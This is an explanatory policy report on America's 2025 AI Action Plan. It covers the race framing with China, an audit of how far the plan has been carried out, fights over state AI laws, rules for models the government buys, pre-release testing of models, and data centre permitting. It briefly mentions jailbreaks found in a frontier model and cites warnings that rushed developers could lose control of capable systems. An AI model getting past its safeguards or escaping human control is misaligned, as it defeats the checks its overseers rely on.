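# America's AI Action Plan (July 2025): its aims, its assumptions about an AI race, and its results so far

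## What the plan is and what it assumes about a race

*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, is the Trump administration's main policy statement on artificial intelligence (AI). It lists about a hundred steps that federal agencies should take to keep the United States ahead of other countries, above all China, in building AI and in getting the rest of the world to use American AI.

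### Origin and legal force

President Trump ordered the plan on 23 January 2025, in his first week back in office, by signing the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). It replaced his predecessor's 2023 executive order on AI, which he had revoked on his first day. An executive order is a president's binding instruction to federal agencies. This one made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave three officials 180 days to write a plan for doing so. All three signed the plan: Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP); David Sacks, then the president's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who signed in his second role as national security adviser.

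OSTP asked the public for suggestions for the plan on 6 February 2025 (NITRD, *Comments Received in Response to…*), and in April the White House (2025) released more than 10,000 replies. Dean Ball, an OSTP adviser, did most of the drafting. In an interview for Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he said that agencies sent in edits and that whoever was drafting the text decided between them when two agencies wanted opposite things. Analysts at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, found many of the best-known respondents' requests in the final text, including faster building permits and support for open models. They also noted that the plan doesn't mention immigration, which Google and many others had stressed as a source of AI talent.

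The plan has three parts, which the White House calls pillars. The longest, on innovation, has 58 recommendations on loosening regulation, spreading AI through business and government, retraining workers and funding research. The infrastructure pillar has 29, mostly about permits, the electricity grid, chip factories, skilled trades and cybersecurity. The international pillar has 16, about selling American AI to allies, keeping advanced chips from rivals, and testing the most capable models for dangers to national security.

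The plan is not law. Ball called it "more of a report" than an order, and CSET's analysts stressed that it only makes proposals, limited to tools the federal government already has. Carrying them out requires agencies to write rules or guidance, Congress to approve funding, private companies to build data centres, and foreign governments to want the exports. Overriding a state's law normally requires an act of Congress.

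Trump gave part of the plan binding force on the day it came out by signing three executive orders. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that these orders bind federal agencies, within the limits of a president's powers. Order 14318 speeds up federal permits for data centres. Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", sets conditions against ideological bias in the models that agencies buy. Order 14320 creates a programme to promote exports of American AI technology.

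### Five claims behind the recommendations

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio base their recommendations on several claims about how the world works. They mostly assert these claims, with only brief arguments, but each is specific enough to check.

1. **There is a race, and a country can win it.** The signatories compare it to the space race, which "we won". If they are right, there should be some point at which one side is ahead for good.
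2. **Size decides who benefits.** "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem" will set world standards and take the economic and military gains. An ecosystem here means the chips, data centres, models, applications and users that depend on one another. A country with a smaller ecosystem that set the standard anyway would count against the claim.
3. **Regulation slows the leader.** Companies freed from rules should then build AI, or spread it, measurably faster than they otherwise would.
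4. **Electricity is the bottleneck.** The signatories write that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid. In the chapter on adoption, though, they name a different bottleneck: large, established organisations, such as those in healthcare, are slow to take AI up. Both can be true, one of building AI and the other of using it, but no number of power stations will persuade a hospital to change its record-keeping.
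5. **Allies whom America does not supply will turn to its rivals.** The test is what such buyers do: whether they buy Chinese systems, wait, or build their own.

The administration has not changed its position. Its website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, still opens with the race and the importance of having the largest AI ecosystem. In September 2026, Trump proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this line as typical of the American mood.

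### Is it a race?

People who speak of an AI race with China can mean two rather different contests. One is a race to a particular machine: artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or beats people at most cognitive tasks. On this view whoever builds it first gains a lasting advantage over everyone else. The other is a contest for customers. Sacks defined victory in that sense when he said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". (A stack is the whole set of layers, from chips up to applications.)

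The plan mainly treats the AI race as a contest for customers. It never uses the term AGI, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Yet the title and the comparison with the Moon landings imply a finish line, as in a race to build AGI. Much of the argument about the plan comes from this mixing of the two kinds of race.

The best case for racing to AGI rests on a feedback loop, which Rendall and his co-authors describe although they oppose racing. AI systems already help engineers write the software for new AI systems, and better systems help more. If the loop runs fast enough, it produces what researchers call an intelligence explosion, and a lead of a few months might then grow into one that no rival could close. Someone who believes this and fears what the Chinese government would do with such a lead has a strong reason to hurry.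 In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, accordingly recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI first, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) recount in *Against racing to AGI*.

The commercial case is stronger because it doesn't depend on such a forecast. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a paper from the consultancy American Global Strategies, presents AI as a general-purpose technology used in finance, logistics, medicine and intelligence work, so that a lead in it strengthens a country broadly. It concludes that America must compete for worldwide adoption on price and quantity as well as performance. Early suppliers would have an advantage, because a ministry that has trained its staff and written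 its software around one country's systems will not readily switch. China does intend to compete, since its government announced in 2017 that it meant to be a world leader in AI by 2030.

Neither case includes a finish line. The space race more or less had one, when Americans walked on the Moon in 1969, but a race for market share doesn't, because a supplier can later lose the customers it has won. Even a lead in AGI might not last. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect espionage to wipe out any advantage quickly. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countries could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligent system would struggle to defeat. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society accepts that the competition with China and its risks are real. But he argues that a strategy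 of maximum speed towards a supposed finish line rests on an incomplete understanding of the contest, and could do more harm than the threat it is meant to meet.

Critics who have looked closely at what China's government has published also doubt that China is in the race. The best known of them, the Cambridge professor Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* with the researcher Kristy Loke for The Wire China in 2025. They report that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt that AGI is close, that the leadership has not made it a national target, and that there is no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. The government wants growth and expects to get it by using AI across the economy.

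China's official documents support them. Its main AI strategy, the "AI Plus" initiative, aims to bring AI applications into one industry after another and does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 article by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which Premier Li Qiang announced in Shanghai in July 2025, within days of the American plan's release, calls for "global solidarity" in developing AI safely and for shared technical standards. Funding figures also support them. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, has raised around $2 billion in total, according to Transformer, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

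This evidence has limits, because a published strategy shows what a government wants people to read. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI, even if the state's documents don't mention it. The restraint may also be partly forced. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer advanced chips and less capital, Chinese laboratories would be unwise to bet everything on scale. More chips could change that. Still, the judgement has held up for more than a year. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues also concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

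The finding weakens the plan less than its critics tend to suppose. It weakens the case for a dash for AGI. But if winning means that the world runs on your technology, as Sacks described it, then a government that promotes adoption at home and supports free models for users abroad is competing in the same race. A point that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke make in passing should trouble the plan's defenders more. They credit three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, with setting the global standard for the performance of open models. These companies did so with far less money and computing power than their American rivals, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the largest ecosystem sets the standards.

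Another objection is that talk of a race could encourage countries to race. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which each side arms because it fears the other will, giving the other good reason to arm too. Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in an AI version. The United States might lose the race it had started. Fear of a sudden shift in power, together with automated weapons that leave less time to think, might lead to war. Developers in a hurry might also cut corners on safety and lose control of systems more capable than themselves. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" because believing it could make it come true.

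Direct evidence of this effect is thin so far. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the American plan came out. She heard a Chinese participant at one meeting say that its opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. There is more evidence that companies use the race to argue against rules at home. Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission to the plan's public consultation mentions China more than 30 times and uses it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules. The companies' interest in the outcome doesn't make them wrong, and their critics have connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic, a company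 that wants tighter controls on chips for China.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent answered the safety objection by writing that the real threat to AI safety is letting any country but the United States set the global standard. This assumes there will be a single standard, which is part of what the critics dispute.

Ball's defence has more to do with when to regulate than with whether a race exists. He takes superintelligence seriously, but he told the podcast 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that his "big concern" was that governing AI too early would lock society into a bad arrangement and bring about the outcome people feared. Wiblin, who interviewed him, sums up the alternative as "robust" measures, which nobody is likely to regret however the technology develops. The plan recommends some measures of this kind, including a research programme on interpretability (working out why a model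 produces a given answer) and government tests of frontier models, the most capable of their time. Ball later said in The Cognitive Revolution's episode *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he had written partly for the same officials a little later, when they would take AGI more seriously and might read the document differently.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, judged the plan's proposals "far superior to the rhetoric". His judgment is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the plan ignores safety. But better proposals don't ease the security dilemma, since foreign governments read the rhetoric too.

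On the evidence, the rivalry is real, but there is no point at which one side wins. Readers can check whether agencies have done what the plan recommends, but they can't judge the plan by who has won.

### The Wilson Center's audit

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) is the fullest public attempt to track whether the plan has been carried out. The Washington think tank looked for public evidence that anyone had acted on each recommendation as of 27 August 2026.

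The plan has 103 bullet points under its headings for recommended actions, although one of them, on building national-security tests for AI, appears twice in the same words. This count is consistent with the "over 90 Federal policy actions" that the White House (2025) announced at the launch, and merging a few that overlap would bring it down into the nineties.

The Wilson Center found a completed "public administrative output" for seven of the 103 recommendations, meaning that an agency had published, launched or set up something that met the recommendation. It rated 54 as partly implemented, nine as still in progress and 33 as "not publicly verifiable". After thirteen months, about three-fifths of the recommendations had therefore been at least partly implemented, but only about 7 per cent were complete even by this administrative measure.

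Some of the 33 recommendations may have failed, but not necessarily all. Several ask the intelligence agencies for work that they would never announce, such as collecting information on foreign AI projects. In biosecurity, the auditors looked for a new system for companies that make DNA to order to warn one another about suspicious customers. They found none, but acknowledged that some work may not be public.

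"Completed" also needs careful interpretation, because the plan often uses weak verbs such as "explore", "consider" and "convene". One recommendation is to "explore the need" for a nationwide water permit for data centres, which an agency could satisfy with a memo concluding there is none. The audit also gives every recommendation the same weight, so holding two meetings a year on testing methods counts as much as stabilising the national grid. An administration can raise its score quickly by doing the paperwork first, and the Wilson Center found the record strongest where a department could meet a recommendation by issuing a document.

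The plan called for the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other agencies, to create a "procurement toolbox" that would let any agency choose easily among AI models. The toolbox now exists, and the Wilson Center counts it among the clearest outputs of the plan's innovation pillar. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that four agencies, including the General Services Administration, were not systematically collecting lessons from the AI they had bought. Nobody can yet say whether the government buys AI any better than it did before.

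Some progress toward the plan's aims came from private companies or began before the plan. The plan called for a market in which a start-up or a university could buy computing power for immediate or future use, as traders buy oil, instead of signing long contracts with the big cloud companies. No such federal market exists, but in August 2026 the chip maker Nvidia and six financial institutions signed preliminary agreements to finance computing power through platforms of their own. The National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data, reports having supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. Its pilot was already running when the plan appeared, so only part of that support can be credited to the plan.

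About eleven months in, Ball estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of his mental to-do list was done. He was measuring against what he had hoped for, so his figure and the Wilson Center's do not measure the same thing. The Wilson Center's review praises the plan for treating energy, infrastructure and applications as one system, and attributes the slow pace of construction to how hard it has become to build anything in America. For the next review, the Wilson Center wants different evidence, such as shorter waits for permits and grid connections, working facilities on federal land, and export applications that have led to financed contracts.

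## Fewer federal rules, pressure on state laws, and tests of new models

The plan opens with deregulation, in a chapter on "red tape and onerous regulation" that has five recommendations. Three concern the federal government's own rules and cases, and two concern the states, which have since been the focus of most disputes.

### Federal rules

The federal government had less AI regulation to remove than the chapter's title suggests, because Congress had never passed a general AI law and President Biden's 2023 order was no longer in force. That left older laws that also cover AI, such as those on medical devices and lending. The plan called on OSTP to ask businesses and the public which regulations hindered AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, was then to work with agencies to revise or repeal them.

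OSTP put out its request in September 2025, but the Wilson Center's list of what followed does not include any rule that an agency repealed. This may be partly because an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that will stand up in court before it can withdraw a formal regulation.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had an easier job because it was reviewing its own cases. The plan asked it to drop theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation" and, where appropriate, to reopen old settlements. In December 2025 the FTC set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce customer reviews on request. This is a real but small result, and too little federal regulation has been removed so far to test the claim that regulation slows the leader in the AI race.

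### Executive Order 14365 and the states

On 1 July 2025, three weeks before the plan appeared, the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the moratorium a failed attempt by Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. Nearly all of his fellow Republicans voted to remove it.

The plan was milder, proposing that agencies awarding AI-related funding consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding where the state's rules might make it less effective. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to check whether state AI rules interfered with its work. But the plan also promised not to interfere with "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation, without explaining how to tell them from burdensome ones.

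House Republican leaders considered another attempt to block state AI laws in November 2025, this time through the annual defence bill. A draft executive order against such laws leaked the same month. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, suspected in *Key Takeaways from the 2025 Elections and 2026 State Partisan Control* (2025) that the leak was meant to pressure Congress. If so, it failed, and Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December.

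The White House's order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), goes well beyond the plan. It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list had to include any that require models to alter truthful outputs or that might force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution.

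States on that list would lose access to the "non-deployment" funds left over from a federal programme that pays for building broadband networks. Other agencies were to see whether they could attach similar conditions to their own grants. A state that already had an offending law might have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasted. Trump also told the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models and the FTC to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state law.

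None of this cancels a state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, but that covers only the Constitution itself, treaties, statutes passed by Congress, and regulations that agencies issue under those statutes. It doesn't cover a president's instructions to his own staff. He can send lawyers to argue that a state law already conflicts with federal law, and a judge then decides. The lawyers might argue that the state law burdens trade between states, compels speech, or makes it impossible to obey a federal rule. Similarly, agencies can add conditions to grants only where Congress has let them, which is why the order cuts off broadband money only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

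The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, has made this case at every stage. Days after the signing, its director, Alan Butler, wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order partly supports his point, because it also calls for a bill to override those laws.

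The FTC's part shows how hard the indirect route is. Its statement was due in March 2026, but in July the commission voted 2–0 only to seek comment on a draft. The draft argued that a law like Colorado's was "impliedly preempted" where it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. Its theory is that a state that forces a model to distort a true answer also forces the model's maker to deceive customers. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. Even a final version would be only the commission's opinion of the law, and courts could disagree.

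### Colorado gives way, other states go ahead

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies that build or use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending to guard against discrimination. Trump's order singled it out as a law that "may even force AI models to produce false results". Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. Before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law relies mainly on giving people notice, and EPIC said it had lost "many important safety and testing requirements".

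The administration got much of what it wanted in Colorado without winning a case, though how much the lawsuits contributed is less clear. Polis had expressed doubts when he signed the original law, and the legislature had already postponed it in 2025. According to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), the White House has also directly pressured Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah, which it can do without a legal theory.

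Other states went ahead with their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. It will be the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

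These three laws are a fair test of the argument for a single national standard. Trump's order objects to "50 discordant" sets of rules, which weigh most on start-ups that can't afford lawyers in every state. It adds that some states in effect regulate companies beyond their borders. The principle of a single standard is hard to dispute. Even MultiState, which doubts the order's legal force, says one standard would "of course" be preferable.

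But the rules for frontier developers don't fit the complaint very well. They differ on deadlines and audits but require broadly the same things, and the heaviest duties fall on a few very large companies. A law like Colorado's original one is a better example because it covered ordinary businesses that merely use AI. American developers have kept releasing more capable models since California's law took effect. The law may still have held them back, since nobody knows what they would have done without it, but "paralyzing", the word the plan borrows from Vice President Vance, seems overstated.

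As MultiState pointed out, no federal framework existed in December 2025 to replace the state laws. Preempting them at that point would have left no rules in their place.

### The search for a federal law

In an outline sent to Congress on 20 March 2026, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override some state AI laws but leave states their powers over child protection, zoning, procurement and public services. EPIC called the outline "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

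On 4 June two members of the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would impose federal safety requirements on developers of advanced models, including checks by independent organisations. In exchange, states would be barred for three years from passing or enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that "development" covers everything a developer does before a model's deployment. States could still regulate what happened after that.

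The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft bill. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that the bill did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Much of the criticism reflects a worry that preemption is immediate and certain, while federal protections depend on how well an agency enforces them.

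On 23 July the same sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its requirements, including risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, would rise with the size of the developer. Obernolte said it would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). States could not add new obligations for developers on risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. They would keep their laws on children, state purchasing, and the businesses and people who use AI.

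So the bill would override the kind of law that California, New York and Illinois have passed, but leave in place most of the laws that trouble small companies. It would do little to spare start-ups from a patchwork of state laws. It makes more sense as a way to give the largest developers a single regulator for catastrophic risks, which is a respectable aim but not the one in Trump's order.

On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", in which federal law sets a minimum and states may go further. The White House wants a ceiling, which states could not exceed. A floor would protect people in states with no AI law, but companies would still face much of the patchwork of state laws they complain about. Somebody would also have to decide whether a state law is "more protective" than the federal one, which is easy when the state sets a shorter reporting deadline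 and much harder when it requires a different kind of audit.

### Buying only "neutral" models

The government can set terms more freely when it is the customer. The plan recommended that it contract only with developers whose models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", and Executive Order 14319 turned this into two conditions for the large language models that agencies buy. A model must be truthful when asked for facts or analysis, which includes admitting uncertainty. It must also be neutral, meaning that its developer may not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

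Under OMB's guidance, issued in December 2025, agencies must write both conditions into their contracts and rely mainly on documents to check that a model meets them. Sellers have to supply, among other things, an acceptable use policy, a technical description of the model and a way for users to report bad answers. Agencies can ask for more, including the standing instructions that a developer gives its model, but should avoid demanding the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). Relying on documents is sensible because no accepted test can certify that a model is politically neutral, but it means that agencies mostly learn what companies say about their own products.

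Critics object that the policy is itself a political test of speech, and its wording supports their objection. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma. The plan also directed the government's standards institute to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. These targets are all associated with one political side, so officials probably wanted more than neutrality.

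The defence of the order is that the government may choose what it buys, nobody has to sell to it, and a developer can keep its judgments if it is open about them. American courts generally let the government set terms for what it pays for, but they are more suspicious when it uses a contract to control what a company says elsewhere. The order could raise this problem because developers tend to build one main model for all their customers, so a condition meant for federal offices may shape the answers that everyone else gets. The administration also objects to compelled disclosure when states require it. Order 14365 targets state laws that might force AI companies to reveal information in breach of the First Amendment.

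### Testing models before release

The plan's security chapter called for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to evaluate frontier models "in partnership with frontier AI developers" for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The reasoning was that American models lead the world, so their risks indicate which dangerous capabilities adversaries will soon have. The chapter did not specify when the tests should happen or what the government should do if a model failed.

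In March 2026, leaders of Anthropic told the White House that the company's new system, known as Mythos or Fable, was an "unstoppable weapon", according to people cited by the Wilson Center. Around the start of June, Trump signed an order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Under the order, the government asks some companies for 30 days with a model before they release it, according to Mitchell's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*.

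That same month, the administration went further with Anthropic after some of the company's partners found jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its developer's safeguards. It imposed a temporary export control that limited access to the system for anyone who wasn't a "US person". An industry accord and a task force followed in September, along with an order under which agencies now write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term is not a claim about what a system can do.

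The request for early access mostly carries out the plan. It is voluntary, it concerns national security, and the government will learn more about what a model can do by examining it before release than after. But the request fits less well with the plan's rhetoric. Biden's 2023 order had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety-test results with the government, and the plan's signatories called that order the beginning of "an onerous regulatory regime". Less than a year later, Trump was asking companies to hold back a finished product for a month. His request has no legal force, but a company that sells to the government and hopes to avoid an export control may feel pressure to comply.

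The export control departs from the plan, which wanted such controls to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from rivals, and wanted American models sold to allies. Restricting access for everyone who isn't a US person shut out those allies too. The restriction was temporary, and the jailbreaks may have justified it, but foreign governments deciding whose AI to build on have now seen Washington restrict access at short notice.

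It is hard to say whether the tests have made anyone safer. The published CAISI evaluations that the Wilson Center lists are all of Chinese models, and the center found no public record of how agencies use the results. Secrecy may be right when a report would describe how to misuse a model, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the programme's work.

### Critics, and a new Congress

Many of the plan's opponents thought it favoured the industry too much, a complaint that *White House unveils sweeping plan to "win" global AI race through deregulation* (Edwards, 2025) reported within a day of the launch. By then, about 90 labour, consumer, civil-rights and environmental groups had called for a rival "People's AI Action Plan" that would put the interests of workers and families ahead of those of technology companies. This was more a statement of principles than a programme, and it had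 no prospect of passing a Republican Congress.

That changed on 3 November 2026, when Democrats won both the House and the Senate. At least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands, according to the Associated Press count cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). From January, Democrats will run the committees and can call AI executives to testify under oath. They plan bills on independent testing of advanced models and on liability when AI causes harm, according to *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress*, a Reuters report (AsiaOne, 2026). Trahan had already proposed the CLAIM Act in October, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

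Forecasts of what will pass differ widely. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act within months, with mandatory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. He thinks Trump might sign it because he hates losing. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push Democrats towards lighter rules, and welcomes this. In *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures*, Janet Haven (2026), who heads the research institute Data & Society, fears that the industry's money will win Democrats over, and says this has happened before.

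Democrats would probably need Republican votes to override a veto of new AI rules. An override takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Hashim's early estimate gave Democrats 56 senators and at most 261 representatives, which would leave them 11 votes short in the Senate and at least 29 short in the House. They could instead attach AI rules to a spending or defence bill that Trump can't easily refuse, and a serious accident might change minds quickly. A Reuters poll from October found that most voters already want new rules.

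Trump's own chances of getting a federal limit on state AI rules through this Congress are worse, because he would need votes from Democrats who now want a federal minimum that states can exceed. A deadlock would suit the states. By the end of November, neither his task force nor the FTC's theory had produced a court ruling against any of their AI laws. Unless one comes in the next few weeks, New York's and Illinois's laws will join California's in force at the start of January.

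## Data centres, electricity and jobs

The plan's infrastructure pillar is based on the claim that electricity is the bottleneck in building AI, and its main remedy is faster federal permits. Executive Order 14318 directed agencies to speed up permitting. The PORTS Technology Campus in southern Ohio, beside a disused federal uranium enrichment plant, is the clearest example of what the order changes.

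SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, plans a 10-gigawatt complex there. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. OpenAI has agreed to lease about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity for 20 years, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* (2026).

### One data centre, from site to power supply

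Under the order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), a project qualifies for help if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, it protects national security, or one of four cabinet secretaries has designated it. The order defines a data centre project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts for AI, so every such project passes the megawatt test. The dollar threshold matters mainly for supporting projects such as power lines and chip factories. PORTS exceeds the megawatt threshold by a factor of about 100.

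The plan asked agencies to find federal sites for data centres and their power plants, but the Energy Department had already listed 16 candidates in April 2025. That list included Portsmouth, the site in Ohio, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*. After the plan came out, the department chose four sites for a first round: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. At Savannah River, officials have picked a contractor, Amentum, to negotiate a lease for a data centre with its own power plant, but the Wilson Center found no final lease.

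Portsmouth was not one of the four sites, but a company has already leased about 189 acres of federal land there for AI data centres, according to the Department of Energy's *Environmental Site Assessment (ESA) of Batch 1 Leased Property* (2026). Most of the campus will stand on private land next to the federal site, where the developer's application for help with federal permits, SB Energy's *Portsmouth Data Center*, covers about 2,700 acres.

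The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to review the environmental effects of what they approve or fund. These reviews often take five years or more, according to MPR News' *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). The order lets agencies avoid these reviews by creating or borrowing "categorical exclusions", which exempt types of action that normally do little harm. It also requires them to presume that a grant or loan covering less than half of a project's cost doesn't trigger a review.

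Neither the exclusions nor the funding rule helps PORTS much. The Energy Department used an exclusion for a survey of the leased land, but the complex needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, and that permit requires a review. SB Energy expects no federal money for the data centre, so the funding rule is irrelevant there. The rule might matter for the gas plants, for which the Commerce Department has awarded funding under a trade deal with Japan.

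Builders need the Corps's permission to fill wetlands. For small, routine cases it issues nationwide permits, which approve a whole class of work in advance. The plan called only for a review of whether data centres needed one. The 2026 permits explicitly cover AI data centres that fill small areas of wetland, according to the Compute Law Blog. SB Energy expects to need an individual permit instead. It also needs a water-quality certificate from Ohio, whose environmental agency reportedly found the application incomplete in July and asked for more information about wetlands, endangered species and alternatives.

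The federal FAST-41 process coordinates such reviews and publishes their timetables, but it waives none of these requirements. The first data centre joined in April 2026. It is an extension to a QTS campus near Richmond, Virginia, that already had four working buildings. The Permitting Council (2026), which runs FAST-41, says QTS expects to start construction by January 2028. As of June 2026, agencies had finished none of the four reviews and expected to finish them a year later (Permitting Dashboard, *QTS Richmond Technology Park Data Center 5 (RIC5)*, 2026).

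PORTS joined in June. By late November, agencies had completed two of its four reviews and expected to finish on 29 January 2027, according to the Permitting Dashboard's *PORTS Technology Campus* (2026). They had earlier been scheduled to finish in late December, but in September the council's director gave the Corps more time.

The council reports that projects in FAST-41 reach a decision nearly 18 months sooner than comparable projects outside it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *First Data Center Project Enters Federal 'FAST' Permitting Program*. But developers choose whether to apply, so those who do may be better prepared. The figure is also weak evidence about data centres, since none had been through the process.

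The order has the least effect on the power supply, which is the hardest part. The first 800 megawatts at PORTS, due in 2028, can come largely through the existing network of AEP Ohio, the local utility. Later phases need new power plants and about 50 miles of very high-voltage line. The developers eventually want 9.2 gigawatts of gas generation, but are now seeking approval for a first plant of up to about 2 gigawatts. A state body, the Ohio Power Siting Board, must approve both that plant and the line.

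Many projects also wait for interconnection, the approval and physical linking of a power plant or large user to the grid. Engineers have to check that each new connection won't overload the lines, and applicants queue. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. The Energy Department has offered about $1.9 billion for transmission upgrades, including replacing the wires on existing lines with ones that carry more power (reconductoring).

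The Wilson Center calls these efforts substantial but found no evidence that they had yet added transmission capacity or shortened the queue. Across the whole pillar, it found no completed data centre, delivered megawatt or measurable cut in waiting times attributable to the plan by late August 2026. Thirteen months is a short time for projects of this size, and nobody had promised power at PORTS before 2028. But the only evidence of faster building so far is timetables, and one of the two FAST-41 timetables has already slipped.

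### What companies would have built anyway

Private companies are spending far more than the federal programmes. For 2026, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). Together that is as much as $740 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025. Not all of it pays for American data centres, but the Energy Department's $1.9 billion equals only about a quarter of one per cent of the total.

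Most of this building would probably have happened without the plan. The companies were already spending heavily before it appeared, and most data centres stand on private land, where developers need permission from state and local authorities rather than federal agencies. *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026) makes the point about permission in relation to the new federal permitting law, and it applies equally to the executive order.

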